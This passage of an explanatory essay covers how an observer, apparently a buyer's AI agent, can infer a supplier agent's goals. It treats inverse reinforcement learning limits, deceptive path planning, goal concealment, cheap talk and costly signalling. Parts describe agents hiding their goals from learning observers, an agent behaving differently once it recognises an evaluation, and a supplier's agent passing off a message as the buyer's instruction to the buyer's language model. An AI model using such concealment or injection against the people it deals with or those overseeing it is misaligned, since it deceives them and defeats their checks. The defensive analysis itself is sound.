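Fixing the planner removes the reversal but leaves some ambiguity. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much ambiguity remains for the three planners that researchers most often assume: perfectly optimal, softmax and *maximal causal entropy*. The last of these maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It suits a traveller who takes a slow direct train because a faster route would fail if they missed one connection.

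Under the softmax and maximal causal entropy, a policy reveals the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from situation s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the situation. Suppose the supplier discounts the next period at γ = 0.9. Add to its goals a pleasure worth 90 in accepting a rush order and a displeasure worth 100 in filling it one period later. Since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, the addition changes none of its choices, and nobody could detect it from them.

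The second kind of change shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose express parcels arrive on the agreed day half the time and a day early the other half. One supplier values both results at 1, while another values arrival on the agreed day at −1 and early arrival at 3. Express shipping is worth 1 on average to both, so if standard shipping is also worth the same to both, they will use express equally often.

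Neither change matters while circumstances stay the same, because the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies identically. An observer using the optimality model learns less: which policies the agent likes best but, except in trivial cases, not how it ranks the others. For example, if a supplier always ships good parts on time, an observer using this model can't tell whether the supplier considers late parts or defective ones worse.

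The hidden differences can affect behaviour when circumstances change. If a new courier always delivers on the agreed day, express shipping is still worth 1 to the first supplier but is now worth −1 to the second. If standard shipping is worth 0 to both, the second supplier will switch to it. Similarly, if the supplier's discount factor falls to 0.8, the rush order that used to be worth 0 is now worth 90 − 80 = 10. Skalse and Abate illustrate the first kind of change with a slippery grid, where an agent that steps right may also slide diagonally up or down. Two reward functions that are equivalent there can lead the agent in opposite directions once the grid is no longer slippery.

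They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. For all three models, they prove that any change in the discount factor or in the effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward function at distance 1 from the true one. The only exception is a change of discount factor in an environment where actions make no difference.

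### When the model of the actor is slightly wrong

The observer may also be wrong about the supplier's circumstances from the start. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that arbitrarily small errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions can also produce large errors in the inferred goals, because the terms that cancel out can be of any size. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.900 and the true one is 0.901. Terms worth 9,000 now and 10,000 one step later cancel under the assumed factor but leave a discrepancy of 10 under the true one, which can outweigh everything else the supplier cares about.

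Some errors do much less damage. If the supplier follows a softmax and the observer uses the wrong β, the observer infers rewards that are too large or too small but in the right order. The choice of β affected the verdict in the truck example because the observer had a fixed list of goals with fixed values and had seen only part of one journey. Skalse and Abate assume instead that the observer knows the whole policy and can adjust the rewards to fit it.

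The softmax model also still identifies the agent's best policies when the agent's errors don't follow the pattern it assumes, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other. But it can give wrong results for a supplier whose most common choice is a mistake, such as one that habitually promises the earliest date. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification.

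Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. A supplier that slightly prefers punctuality might be late 49% of the time, and one that slightly prefers lateness 51%. Their preferences are opposite, but a buyer could not tell them apart from a modest sample of deliveries. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts confusing the two as the largest possible error, even though the mistake would be small for a buyer placing routine orders.

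The other negative results are also worst cases. They prove that some badly wrong reward function fits the behaviour, but don't establish how often a sensible method would choose it. Few suppliers have huge desires that almost exactly cancel out, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such reward functions in advance, but warn that the true one must not be excluded. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of the actor reduced the error in the inferred reward.

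### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

A buyer could stop trying to find the supplier's true goals and only predict what the supplier will do next. This is easier, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that it has limits too. The paper's assumptions are generous. The observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent always does what it believes best serves that goal. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each of its actions leads to in the environment where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its picture of the causes behind those results.

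In their example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients fall into five equally likely cases that nobody can observe directly, and their blood pressure is naturally at level 0 or level 1. The system must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table lists the outcome of treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second, where 1 means the patient gets well and 0 means the patient does not.

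| Case | Natural blood pressure | Results without the drug | Results with the drug, world model A | Results with the drug, world model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who get well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two world models always predict the same results, so no amount of data from that environment could show which one the system uses. With the drug, a system that uses model A prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while one that uses model B prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only for cases 2, 3 and 5, in which nobody has seen blood pressure at level 1.

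The observer can't rely on the patients whose pressure was already at level 1, because they are cases 1 and 4 and may respond differently from the rest. Similarly, how a supplier behaved in weeks when it happened to be short of steel may be a poor guide to what it would do if a new tariff cut off its steel.

### When an action can still be ruled out

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some alternative beats it under every world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one.

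In the medical example, 40% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1. All of them get well with treatment 1 and half of them with treatment 0, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage. The other 60% could all get well only with treatment 1 or only with treatment 0, so the overall advantage is between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

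More familiar conditions would change this. If 80% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1 and responded in the same way, the certain lead would be 0.4 and the unknown part only 0.2. Treatment 1 would win by at least 0.2 under every possible world model. In general, let q be the share of cases already in the new condition, assuming that the choice of action doesn't affect it, and let δ be the difference in success rates within those cases. The observer can rule out the worse action if

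qδ > 1 − q.

Since δ can't exceed 1, q must be more than one half. With δ = 0.5, as in the example, it must be more than two thirds.

A buyer considering its first exclusive contract has only watched the supplier's agent deal with a customer that could leave, so q is 0 and this calculation excludes nothing. A buyer that has tried exclusivity on some product lines is in a better position, because Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action.

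They also relax their assumptions one at a time. Each figure below is the lowest possible advantage of one treatment over the other when the drug fixes blood pressure. An observer could therefore rule out a treatment only if the other's figure were above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal is known and its beliefs about familiar conditions are exact | −0.40 | −0.80 |
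| As above, but those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The goal is hidden, but the agent counts a healthy patient as a success at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The goal is hidden and may have nothing to do with health | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The buyer starts from the last row because it doesn't know the supplier's goal. To move up the table, it needs a reason to think that goal is connected to something it can observe, such as repeat orders.

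By one definition, an agent intends to be fair if, according to its own world model, a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with this intention, and that no record can show that the agent even comes close to it. A small customer therefore can't tell from its own deliveries whether the supplier's agent believes it would have treated that customer the same way had the customer been large.

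### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People do infer each other's goals despite these results, and Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They expect that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, could settle what observation leaves undecided. Inverse planning is then only as well justified as those assumptions, which a buyer can look for in several places.

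A party's competence can often be judged from tasks where its goal is not in doubt. Nearly every supplier wants to get paid, so if a supplier's agent never forgets an invoice but keeps losing track of the buyer's deliveries, general incompetence is a poor explanation. The direction of errors is also evidence of intent. If honest billing errors were equally likely to favour either side, ten in a row would all favour the supplier about once in a thousand times. But an honest firm may catch the errors that cost it money sooner than the others, so the real chance is probably higher.

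The buyer could also study similar agents whose goals it knows. If it learns which language model the supplier's agent runs on, it can give the same model honest instructions and count the mistakes to estimate how often a good-faith supplier fails, provided the supplier's prompts and tools are not too different. Learning a planner from data in a more general way is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical problems when they tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

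The buyer can base assumptions about the supplier's goals on its payment terms, its margins and the value of its other contracts, which show what it stands to gain from each kind of conduct. A supplier that earns most of its revenue from repeat orders has little reason to want the buyer's production line to stop, so the buyer can judge competent malice unlikely even before the first delivery. The supplier's conduct towards other customers also helps. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even an observer who knows how much each agent cares about the others can't fully separate an agent's own wants from that concern without seeing the agent in more than one group.

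The agent's beliefs are harder to determine. A supplier that ships to a closed factory may have bad intentions or an old address. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs, but does so by examining the model's internal representations, which the buyer can't see. The buyer can send the correct address and watch the next shipment. If the parcels still go to the closed factory, an old address is a much less likely explanation, as long as the agent reads its messages.

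All of this also assumes that the supplier acts the same way whether or not anyone is drawing conclusions from its behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails once an agent can recognise an evaluation.

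## How a counterparty that knows it is watched changes what its actions reveal

The buyer's agent watches the supplier in order to decide whether to place the next order. The supplier therefore has something to gain from what the buyer's agent believes, and once it realises this, the worth of each action to it becomes

immediate value + expected value of what the receiver will do after seeing it.

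Inverse planning usually counts only an action's immediate value, so it gets the probabilities wrong whenever later gains also matter. In the earlier example, a bad-faith supplier was late with probability 0.6 because lateness was worth 0.41 more to it than punctuality. Suppose punctuality now also improves its chances of winning a large order that it can cheat on, and it values that prospect at 1.26. Punctuality is then worth 0.85 more than lateness, just as it is to a good-faith supplier. Both are late with probability 0.3, so their deliveries no longer help to distinguish them. A buyer's agent that still uses 0.6 will keep treating punctual deliveries as evidence of good faith. After ten deliveries, three of them late, its belief in good faith will have risen from 0.80 to 0.96.

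Honest suppliers may want the large order too. If it is also worth 1.26 to them, they will be late only 11% of the time, and a late delivery will again be evidence of bad faith. But the buyer would need to know these new rates to use that evidence.

### A buyer that shops with the next price in mind

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) presents a small model in which both sides reason about such effects. The roles are the reverse of those in the running example. The seller is the receiver, drawing conclusions from what the buyer does, and the buyer is the counterparty with something to hide.

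An apple and an orange lie at the ends of two corridors. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, gaining the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one, gaining its value minus its price, while the seller earns the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer and seller meet only once.

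The agents differ only in their *depth of reasoning about others*, which is how many layers of "I think that you think" they can model. Each assumes that the other reasons exactly one layer less deeply than it does.

The *naive buyer* treats its two choices as unrelated. Because the totals are fixed, it usually takes the apple when the apple's value to it exceeds the apple's distance.

The *inferring seller* assumes the buyer is naive and estimates the item's value to the buyer from the buyer's choice. If the buyer walked 8 steps for the apple, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to it, so the seller charges just under 8.

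The *misleading buyer* predicts this inference and will accept a worse first fruit to distort it. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0. The table shows the results for a simplified version of the model in which nobody makes random errors.

| First choice | Gain from first fruit | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
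|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 10 − 9 = 1 | about 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 0 − 1 = −1 | about 5 | 5 | 4 |

By taking the apple, the buyer gives up 2 at first and saves 4 later. If the apple were 4 steps away and the orange 6, the same trick would lose the buyer 8 and save only 1, so it would do better to take the orange. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the misleading buyer always took a fruit that was within about two steps, whatever its tastes. At other distances it distorted its choices more subtly. For example, when the apple was 7 steps away, the buyer took it more often than not only if it valued apples above about 7.5. The inferring seller expected that threshold to be 7, so it underestimated the buyer's taste for apples and charged too little for them.

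The *sceptical seller* assumes it faces a misleading buyer. When the buyer takes an apple one step away, the seller ignores the choice and prices both fruits the same. It charges more for an apple that was farther away, but raises the price by less than the extra distance. But if the apple was the farther of the two fruits, the seller treats the choice as very strong evidence, because a misleading buyer with only a mild taste for apples would have taken the nearby orange.

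The *cornered buyer* predicts this scepticism but can do little about it. It gains slightly from small deceptions when the fruits are about equally far away. In other cases it has to behave much like the misleading buyer, since the sceptical seller would otherwise charge a high price for the fruit the buyer prefers.

Alon and colleagues designed these agents only to maximise their own payoffs, not to deceive. A buyer starts to deceive once it can predict what the seller will infer and its interests are opposed to the seller's.

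A receiver doesn't always benefit from reasoning more levels deep about its counterparty. Each added level takes much more computation, and Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason only 1.6 levels deep on average. In their model, the benefits of going deeper seem to level off once the seller becomes sceptical. A sceptical seller that meets a naive buyer disregards honest evidence, and in a related repeated game, agents that overestimated each other's sophistication stopped trusting each other and both lost as a result. A receiver that reasons less deeply than its counterparty can still partly protect itself by noticing behaviour that doesn't fit its expectations.

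### How much an action reveals

*Mutual information* measures how much an action tells an observer, on average, about the goal behind it. For goals g and actions a, it is

I = Σ P(g) P(a | g) log₂ [P(a | g) / P(a)],

where the sum runs over every pair of goal and action, and P(a) is the overall probability of the action across all goals. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

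A buyer's agent that believes in the supplier's good faith with probability 0.8 has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. If good-faith suppliers are late 0.3 of the time and bad-faith ones 0.6, a single delivery resolves only 0.04 bits on average. If both are late 0.3 of the time, the mutual information between the supplier's intent and its punctuality is zero. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) points out that an observer then can't guess the goal from the actions any better than by chance. A positive value is only an upper limit on what an observer learns, because a real observer may not extract everything that the actions reveal.

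In the fruit model, the naive buyer's first choice reveals most when the fruits are about equally far away, since the choice then depends on taste alone. Without random errors, it would reveal 1 bit at equal distances and 0.47 bits when one fruit is a single step away. The misleading buyer reveals much less than the naive one, especially when one fruit is close, because it would take that fruit whatever its tastes and so reveal nothing. The cornered buyer reveals slightly less than the misleading buyer at some distances and about as much at others. The misleading buyer, the first that thinks about the seller, already achieves most of the possible concealment.

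Mutual information doesn't show whether the receiver ends up with a false belief. To measure this, Alon and colleagues compare the buyer's actual behaviour with the behaviour the seller expects, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log₂ [P(a) / E(a)]. Here P(a) is the actual probability of an action and E(a) is the probability the receiver assumes. If a bad-faith supplier is late 0.3 of the time and the buyer's agent expects 0.6, the divergence is 0.3 log₂ 0.5 + 0.7 log₂ 1.75, or about 0.27 bits per delivery. Over ten deliveries, this adds up to the unjustified rise in belief from 0.80 to 0.96.

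The divergence is large when an inferring seller meets a misleading buyer, and much smaller when a sceptical seller meets a cornered one. Scepticism therefore protects the seller from error but doesn't recover the information the buyer has withheld.

### Imitating another type and keeping a poker face

A poker player with a bad hand can act as though the hand were good, or can show the same face whatever the cards. A supplier in bad faith has the same two options. It can imitate an honest supplier, for example by volunteering inspection reports because honest suppliers do. Or it can behave in a way that doesn't depend on its goal, such as by answering every question about stock with the same standard sentence. Both are examples of what game theorists call *pooling*, in which different types of party behave alike.

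What the supplier must do to win the order depends on what the buyer already believes. If the buyer's belief in good faith is 0.80 and its trust threshold is 0.75, the supplier will get the order as long as it reveals nothing about its intent. If the belief is 0.67, revealing nothing leaves it below the threshold, and the supplier gets no order. The supplier then has to do something the buyer still treats as evidence of honesty, which works only if the buyer underestimates how often bad-faith suppliers do the same thing.

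*Information-theoretic models of deception* also covers deception that alters how the victim processes what it receives. A supplier's agent could try this by sending a message that the buyer's language model mistakes for an instruction from the buyer.

Strouse and colleagues trained agents to reveal or hide their goals by adding a reward or a penalty for mutual information. In one test, an agent called Alice had to reach one of two corners at the top of a small grid, while another agent, Bob, watched Alice to work out which corner it was. When trained to help Bob, Alice moved sideways towards the correct corner at once. Alice went straight up and turned only when it had to if it was trained to compete, and Bob then took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when Alice was helping. Both routes were equally short, so Alice could hide its goal without taking longer to reach it.

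In another test, hiding the goal did require a longer route. Alice could pick up a key that opened only the correct door, or go farther for a master key that opened both. In about half of the training runs, the version of Alice trained to hide its goal learned to go for the master key. Bob almost always reached the door before Alice or at the same time when Alice took the direct route, but well under half the time when Alice went for the master key.

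A buyer's agent can't assume that concealment always causes visible waste. If two couriers are equally cheap, a bad-faith supplier can use the one that honest suppliers prefer.

### What deception costs and when it ends

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, studied an agent that tries to hide which of several destinations it is heading for from an observer for as long as possible. They call a step truthful if the observer considers the real destination more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise. If all the destinations are equally likely beforehand, every route starts out deceptive and is truthful by the end, when the observer sees the agent stop. They call the final deceptive step on a route the *last deceptive point*, after which the real destination remains the most likely.

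Let a be the distance from the start to the real destination, b the distance from the start to a false one, and c the distance between the two. Consider a point on the road between the destinations, at a distance x from the real one and c − x from the false one. An observer that compares detours finds the two equally likely if

x − a = (c − x) − b, so x = (c + a − b)/2.

Within a distance x of the real destination, no route can be deceptive with respect to this false destination. If there are several false destinations, the limit is the smallest x.

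Suppose the truck with the scarce parts is really going to the rival customer, Y, which is 12 km from the depot. The buyer's factory, X, is 10 km from the depot and 6 km from Y. The driver can keep X looking at least as likely as Y until the truck is (6 + 12 − 10)/2 = 4 km from Y. Driving via X would do this but lengthen the trip from 12 km to 16 km.

Masters and Sardina measured how much distance deception usually adds, using 50 routes through computer-game maps, each with three false destinations. The last two columns of the table give the share of routes that were still deceptive halfway and nine-tenths of the way to the point where deception becomes impossible.

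| Kind of route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 40% | 22% |
| By way of a false destination | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last possible deceptive point, then on to the real destination | 245.2 | 76% | 62% |
| Cheapest that stays deceptive throughout | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Completely deceptive routes were 15% longer than the shortest route when the agent planned them well, and 74% longer when it simply visited a decoy. A buyer's agent that looks only for large detours would therefore miss the better deceivers. Even the shortest routes, which an agent with nothing to hide would have taken, were still deceptive 40% of the time at the halfway point. So a supplier whose conduct fits both good and bad faith may not be trying to deceive anyone.

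These results assume a naive observer that doesn't expect deception. A person who saw the truck drive past X without stopping would rule out X immediately, while an observer that only compares detours would keep considering X for another 2 km.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, tested 69 people after warning them that the agent they were watching might hide its destination. After seeing a quarter of the path, they guessed the destination hardly better than chance. Early on, they tended to think a false destination more likely than the real one even when the agent was honest, presumably because they expected a trick. In computer tests, the deceptive agents' destinations became easier to infer as the agents went along, and some of their paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

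More generally, an agent can hide its goal better by taking longer to reach it. *Delay-Predictability Trade-offs in Reaching a Secret Goal* proves that a carefully chosen strategy can make an observer's chance of predicting the goal inversely proportional to the time the agent takes, so halving that chance takes twice as long. A buyer can make it harder for a supplier to hide its goal by setting tighter deadlines, but honest suppliers will then miss more of them.

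A counterparty can also hide its priorities if it accepts worse performance. *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) shows that an agent that maximises a utility function can conceal that function this way, and that the more it conceals, the worse it performs. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) extends this to an agent that hides the constraints it works under.

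### When the price is too small or the truth comes too late

An observer is protected from deception only if the counterparty would lose more by deceiving than it expects to gain from being believed. Suppose that filling a trial order properly costs a bad-faith supplier 2, and that the trial could win it a prepaid order on which it can make 10 by cheating. It will fill the trial order properly, as an honest supplier would, so the buyer will learn nothing about its intent, though the buyer may still learn that the supplier can make the parts.

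*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on it for show. In the model, as the rewards for looking good increase, actions reveal more about the ability to put on a show and less about natural behaviour. When a large contract depends on punctuality, for example, a perfect record may mainly identify the suppliers with spare trucks. The paper also finds that showing an agent's actions to more observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. If a buyer shares its punctuality scores with other customers, suppliers have a stronger reason to manage those scores, which may then become less useful to the buyer.

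The truck's last deceptive point is only 4 km from the rival's gate, so the buyer's agent may be certain of the destination only for the last few minutes of the drive. That certainty is of little use if the agent needs two hours to find replacement parts. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco) studies a defender with this problem. An attacker is heading for one of several targets, and the defender has to commit limited resources to one of them in time. If the defender waits, it will know more but may be too late to act.

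In trade, the corresponding moment is the buyer's last chance to withdraw. A supplier that takes payment in advance and ships nothing has revealed its type beyond doubt, but the buyer has already lost its money. Paying in instalments can let the buyer hold back part of the money until after the supplier has to show what it is doing, but this helps only if the supplier ever has to show it. A path always ends somewhere visible, but Masters and Sardina note that other deceptions may take years to come to light or may never do so. For example, a supplier that uses slightly inferior steel might never have to reveal it.

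### Receivers that see too much

The sceptical seller lost information because the buyer knew the seller would use anything it learned to raise the price. A receiver can sometimes do better by arranging to see less. In an example from *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), a chief operating officer needs information from branch managers but can't credibly promise not to exploit it. If the officer sees every action the managers take, their actions reveal nothing, and the officer's expected payoff is 2/3. If the officer sees only a suitably blurred signal of those actions, the managers have enough reason to act differently in different circumstances. The blurring loses some information, but the managers reveal so much more that the officer's expected payoff rises to 5/6.

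A buyer's agent that demands a discount whenever the supplier admits a delay will soon stop hearing about delays. It might learn more if an intermediary passed on only a monthly summary, provided the supplier believed the buyer couldn't get the details.

### When the observer learns as well

A counterparty that always deceives in the same way also produces a pattern. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that an observer may learn to recognise a deceptive movement if an agent keeps using it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 400 trips. After each trip, the observer learned the true destination and updated its predictions. Fixed deceptive behaviour worked at first but then failed, because the observer learned to associate the early part of the path with the destination. An agent that adapted to the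 observer's learning kept it uncertain for much longer, though its paths were slightly longer.

In a version where pirates used the observer's predictions to chase the agent, they caught every kind of agent, even the adaptive one, more often as the observer gained experience. They caught the adaptive agent least often.

This observer learned the truth after every trip, an advantage a buyer would seldom have. A buyer may find out that a shipment was defective, but usually not whether the supplier knew. The deceiver also had an advantage, because Cao and colleagues let it see the observer's predictions after each trip. A buyer's agent can withhold most of that feedback from a supplier by not explaining how it rates suppliers or why it changed an order, although the size of its next order will still give the supplier a hint.

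## When statements and costly signals carry information

The supplier's agent also makes statements, such as promising delivery dates, explaining delays and assuring the buyer that it values the relationship. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* when they cost nothing, don't bind the speaker and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative, because the listener acts on it and a speaker who would be hurt by the listener's mistakes has a reason to tell the truth.

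In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors her performance, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

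A supplier that tells a buyer's agent its truck needs a loading ramp is probably telling the truth, because the wrong dock would hold up its own driver. But if the supplier says "We intend to honour this contract", the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, because good-faith and bad-faith suppliers both want the order and will both say it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, shows more generally that if every type of sender prefers the same response from the receiver, free messages can't change what the receiver does. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which all senders want more cooperation, and shows that even a tiny difference between types in the cost of a message restores some information.

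### When interests partly overlap

Many statements fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who wants the receiver's belief to be close to the truth but slightly off. Suppose the supplier's agent knows how many days a job will take, while the buyer's agent considers every length from 0 to 20 days equally likely. The buyer wants to plan for the true number, but the supplier wants the buyer to plan for two days more, to have some slack.

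An exact figure would not be credible. If the buyer believed it, the supplier would add 2 days. If the buyer subtracted 2 days to compensate, the supplier would add 4, and so on. But the supplier can credibly say "under 6 days" or "6 days or more". The buyer then plans for the middle of the range, which is 3 days or 13. A supplier that needs 4 days would like the buyer to plan for 6. Its only possible exaggeration would make the buyer plan for 13, which is further from 6 than 3 is, so it tells the truth. The boundary has to be at 6 because a supplier that needs exactly 6 days wants the buyer to plan for 8, which is halfway between 3 and 13.

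In this example, the supplier can use at most N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1) times the desired slack is less than 20.

| Slack the supplier wants | Most categories it can credibly use |
|---|---|
| Half a day | 4 |
| 1 day | 3 |
| 2 days | 2 |
| 5 days or more | 1, so its statement reveals nothing |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general conditions, informative talk takes this coarse form and can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem still holds. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which learning agents' messages also tended to become less informative as the sender's bias grew.

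The example assumes that the supplier means to do the job. A supplier that plans to take the money and ship nothing wants the buyer to believe whatever date wins the order. The buyer's agent can therefore use a supplier's estimate to plan production, but not to judge whether the supplier is honest.

It could also ignore everything the supplier says. The supplier would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, so ignoring them would be justified. Farrell and Rabin point out that this outcome is always consistent with rational behaviour, but consider it absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. They suggest starting from the usual meaning of a statement and asking why the speaker would want the listener to believe it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which senders reveal more than the theory predicts,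 while receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

The listener should also ask whether the speaker will still want to keep a promise once the listener believes it. Farrell and Rabin call a promise *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. Suppose the buyer and the supplier are each deciding whether to invest in new machinery for a joint product. Each earns 9 if both invest and 7 if neither does. If only one invests, it earns 0 and the other earns 8.

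The supplier's promise to invest is self-committing, because if the buyer invests, the supplier earns 9 by investing too and only 8 otherwise. But it isn't self-signalling. A supplier that has decided not to invest still wants the buyer to believe the promise, since it then earns 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise is therefore not credible, although Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would often help in practice. A promise to ship goods that the buyer has already paid for is neither self-committing nor self-signalling if the two will never deal again.

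### Paying to be believed

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how a costly action can convey information that costless talk can't. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* < 1, and more productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then correctly infer a worker's productivity from their education.

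A costly signal distinguishes good-faith from bad-faith parties only if they face different costs or different rewards, because otherwise they would all make the same choice. For suppliers, a difference in reward can be enough. Suppose continued dealing is worth 5 to a good-faith supplier but only 3 to a bad-faith one, because the buyer will leave once it discovers the cheating. The buyer asks each supplier to pay for tooling that fits only the buyer's parts. If the tooling costs 4, the good-faith supplier gains 1 by paying and the bad-faith supplier would lose 1, so only the good-faith supplier pays. The same is true at any cost between 3 and 5, but both would pay if the cost were below 3, and neither would if it were above 5.

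Establishing good faith this way takes more than 3 of the 5 that an honest supplier stands to gain. If the buyer puts the probability of good faith at 0.5 and needs 0.75 to order, the signal may be worthwhile, because there would be no deal without it. If the buyer already puts the probability at 0.8, it would have ordered anyway, so the honest supplier loses more than 3 by having to prove itself. Sobel notes that this solution is unreasonable in one respect, because an honest supplier has to spend just as much when dishonest suppliers are extremely rare.

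The method also fails if cheating is too profitable. If the contract includes a large prepaid order on which a bad-faith supplier can make 10, any outlay that deters it will also deter the honest supplier. Only the cheat would accept an outlay between 5 and 10. Lavish spending to win a contract should therefore not reassure the buyer's agent if the supplier could profit by breaking it. Once the supplier has paid for the tooling, the money is gone whether or not it delivers, so the outlay gives it no new reason to deliver.

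### Deposits and the need for a referee

A deposit that the supplier forfeits if it breaches the contract costs good-faith suppliers much less than the tooling does. Suppose a good-faith supplier breaches with probability 0.05, through accidents, and a bad-faith one with probability 0.9. A deposit of D then costs them 0.05D and 0.9D on average. If the bad-faith supplier expects to gain 3, the deposit deters it when 0.9D > 3, so a deposit just above 3.33 is enough. That deposit costs the good-faith supplier about 0.17 on average, compared with more than 3 for the tooling.

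Deposits can also work where upfront costs fail. To deter a supplier that could gain 10 by cheating, the deposit has to be just above 11.1, which would cost an honest supplier about 0.56 on average. Warranties work similarly. Sobel gives the example of a firm that offers a warranty to signal the quality of its goods. A firm with good products can expect few claims.

A deposit works only if somebody can establish whether a breach occurred. If the buyer holds the deposit and decides this itself, it can keep the money by inventing a breach, so an honest supplier may refuse to pay. The parties could instead give the deposit to a neutral third party, which would need a definition of breach that it can check. If there is a delivery record, "arrived by the 1st" is much easier to check than "made every reasonable effort".

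The table shows how mistakes by this referee affect a deposit meant to deter a gain of 3.

| What the referee finds | Deposit must exceed | Average loss to a good-faith supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach | 3.33 | 0.17 |
| Half of all breaches | 6.67 | 0.17 |
| Half of all breaches, plus a false breach in 5% of honoured deals | 6.59 | 0.48 |
| No breaches | No deposit is enough | |

A referee that misses breaches at random doesn't increase an honest supplier's average loss, because the larger deposit offsets the lower chance of forfeiting it. But some honest suppliers may not have that much money to tie up. False findings of breach do more harm, since they fall mostly on suppliers that kept their word. The worst case is a breach that the referee can never detect, such as the slightly inferior steel discussed earlier, and a bad-faith supplier has a strong incentive to choose that kind.

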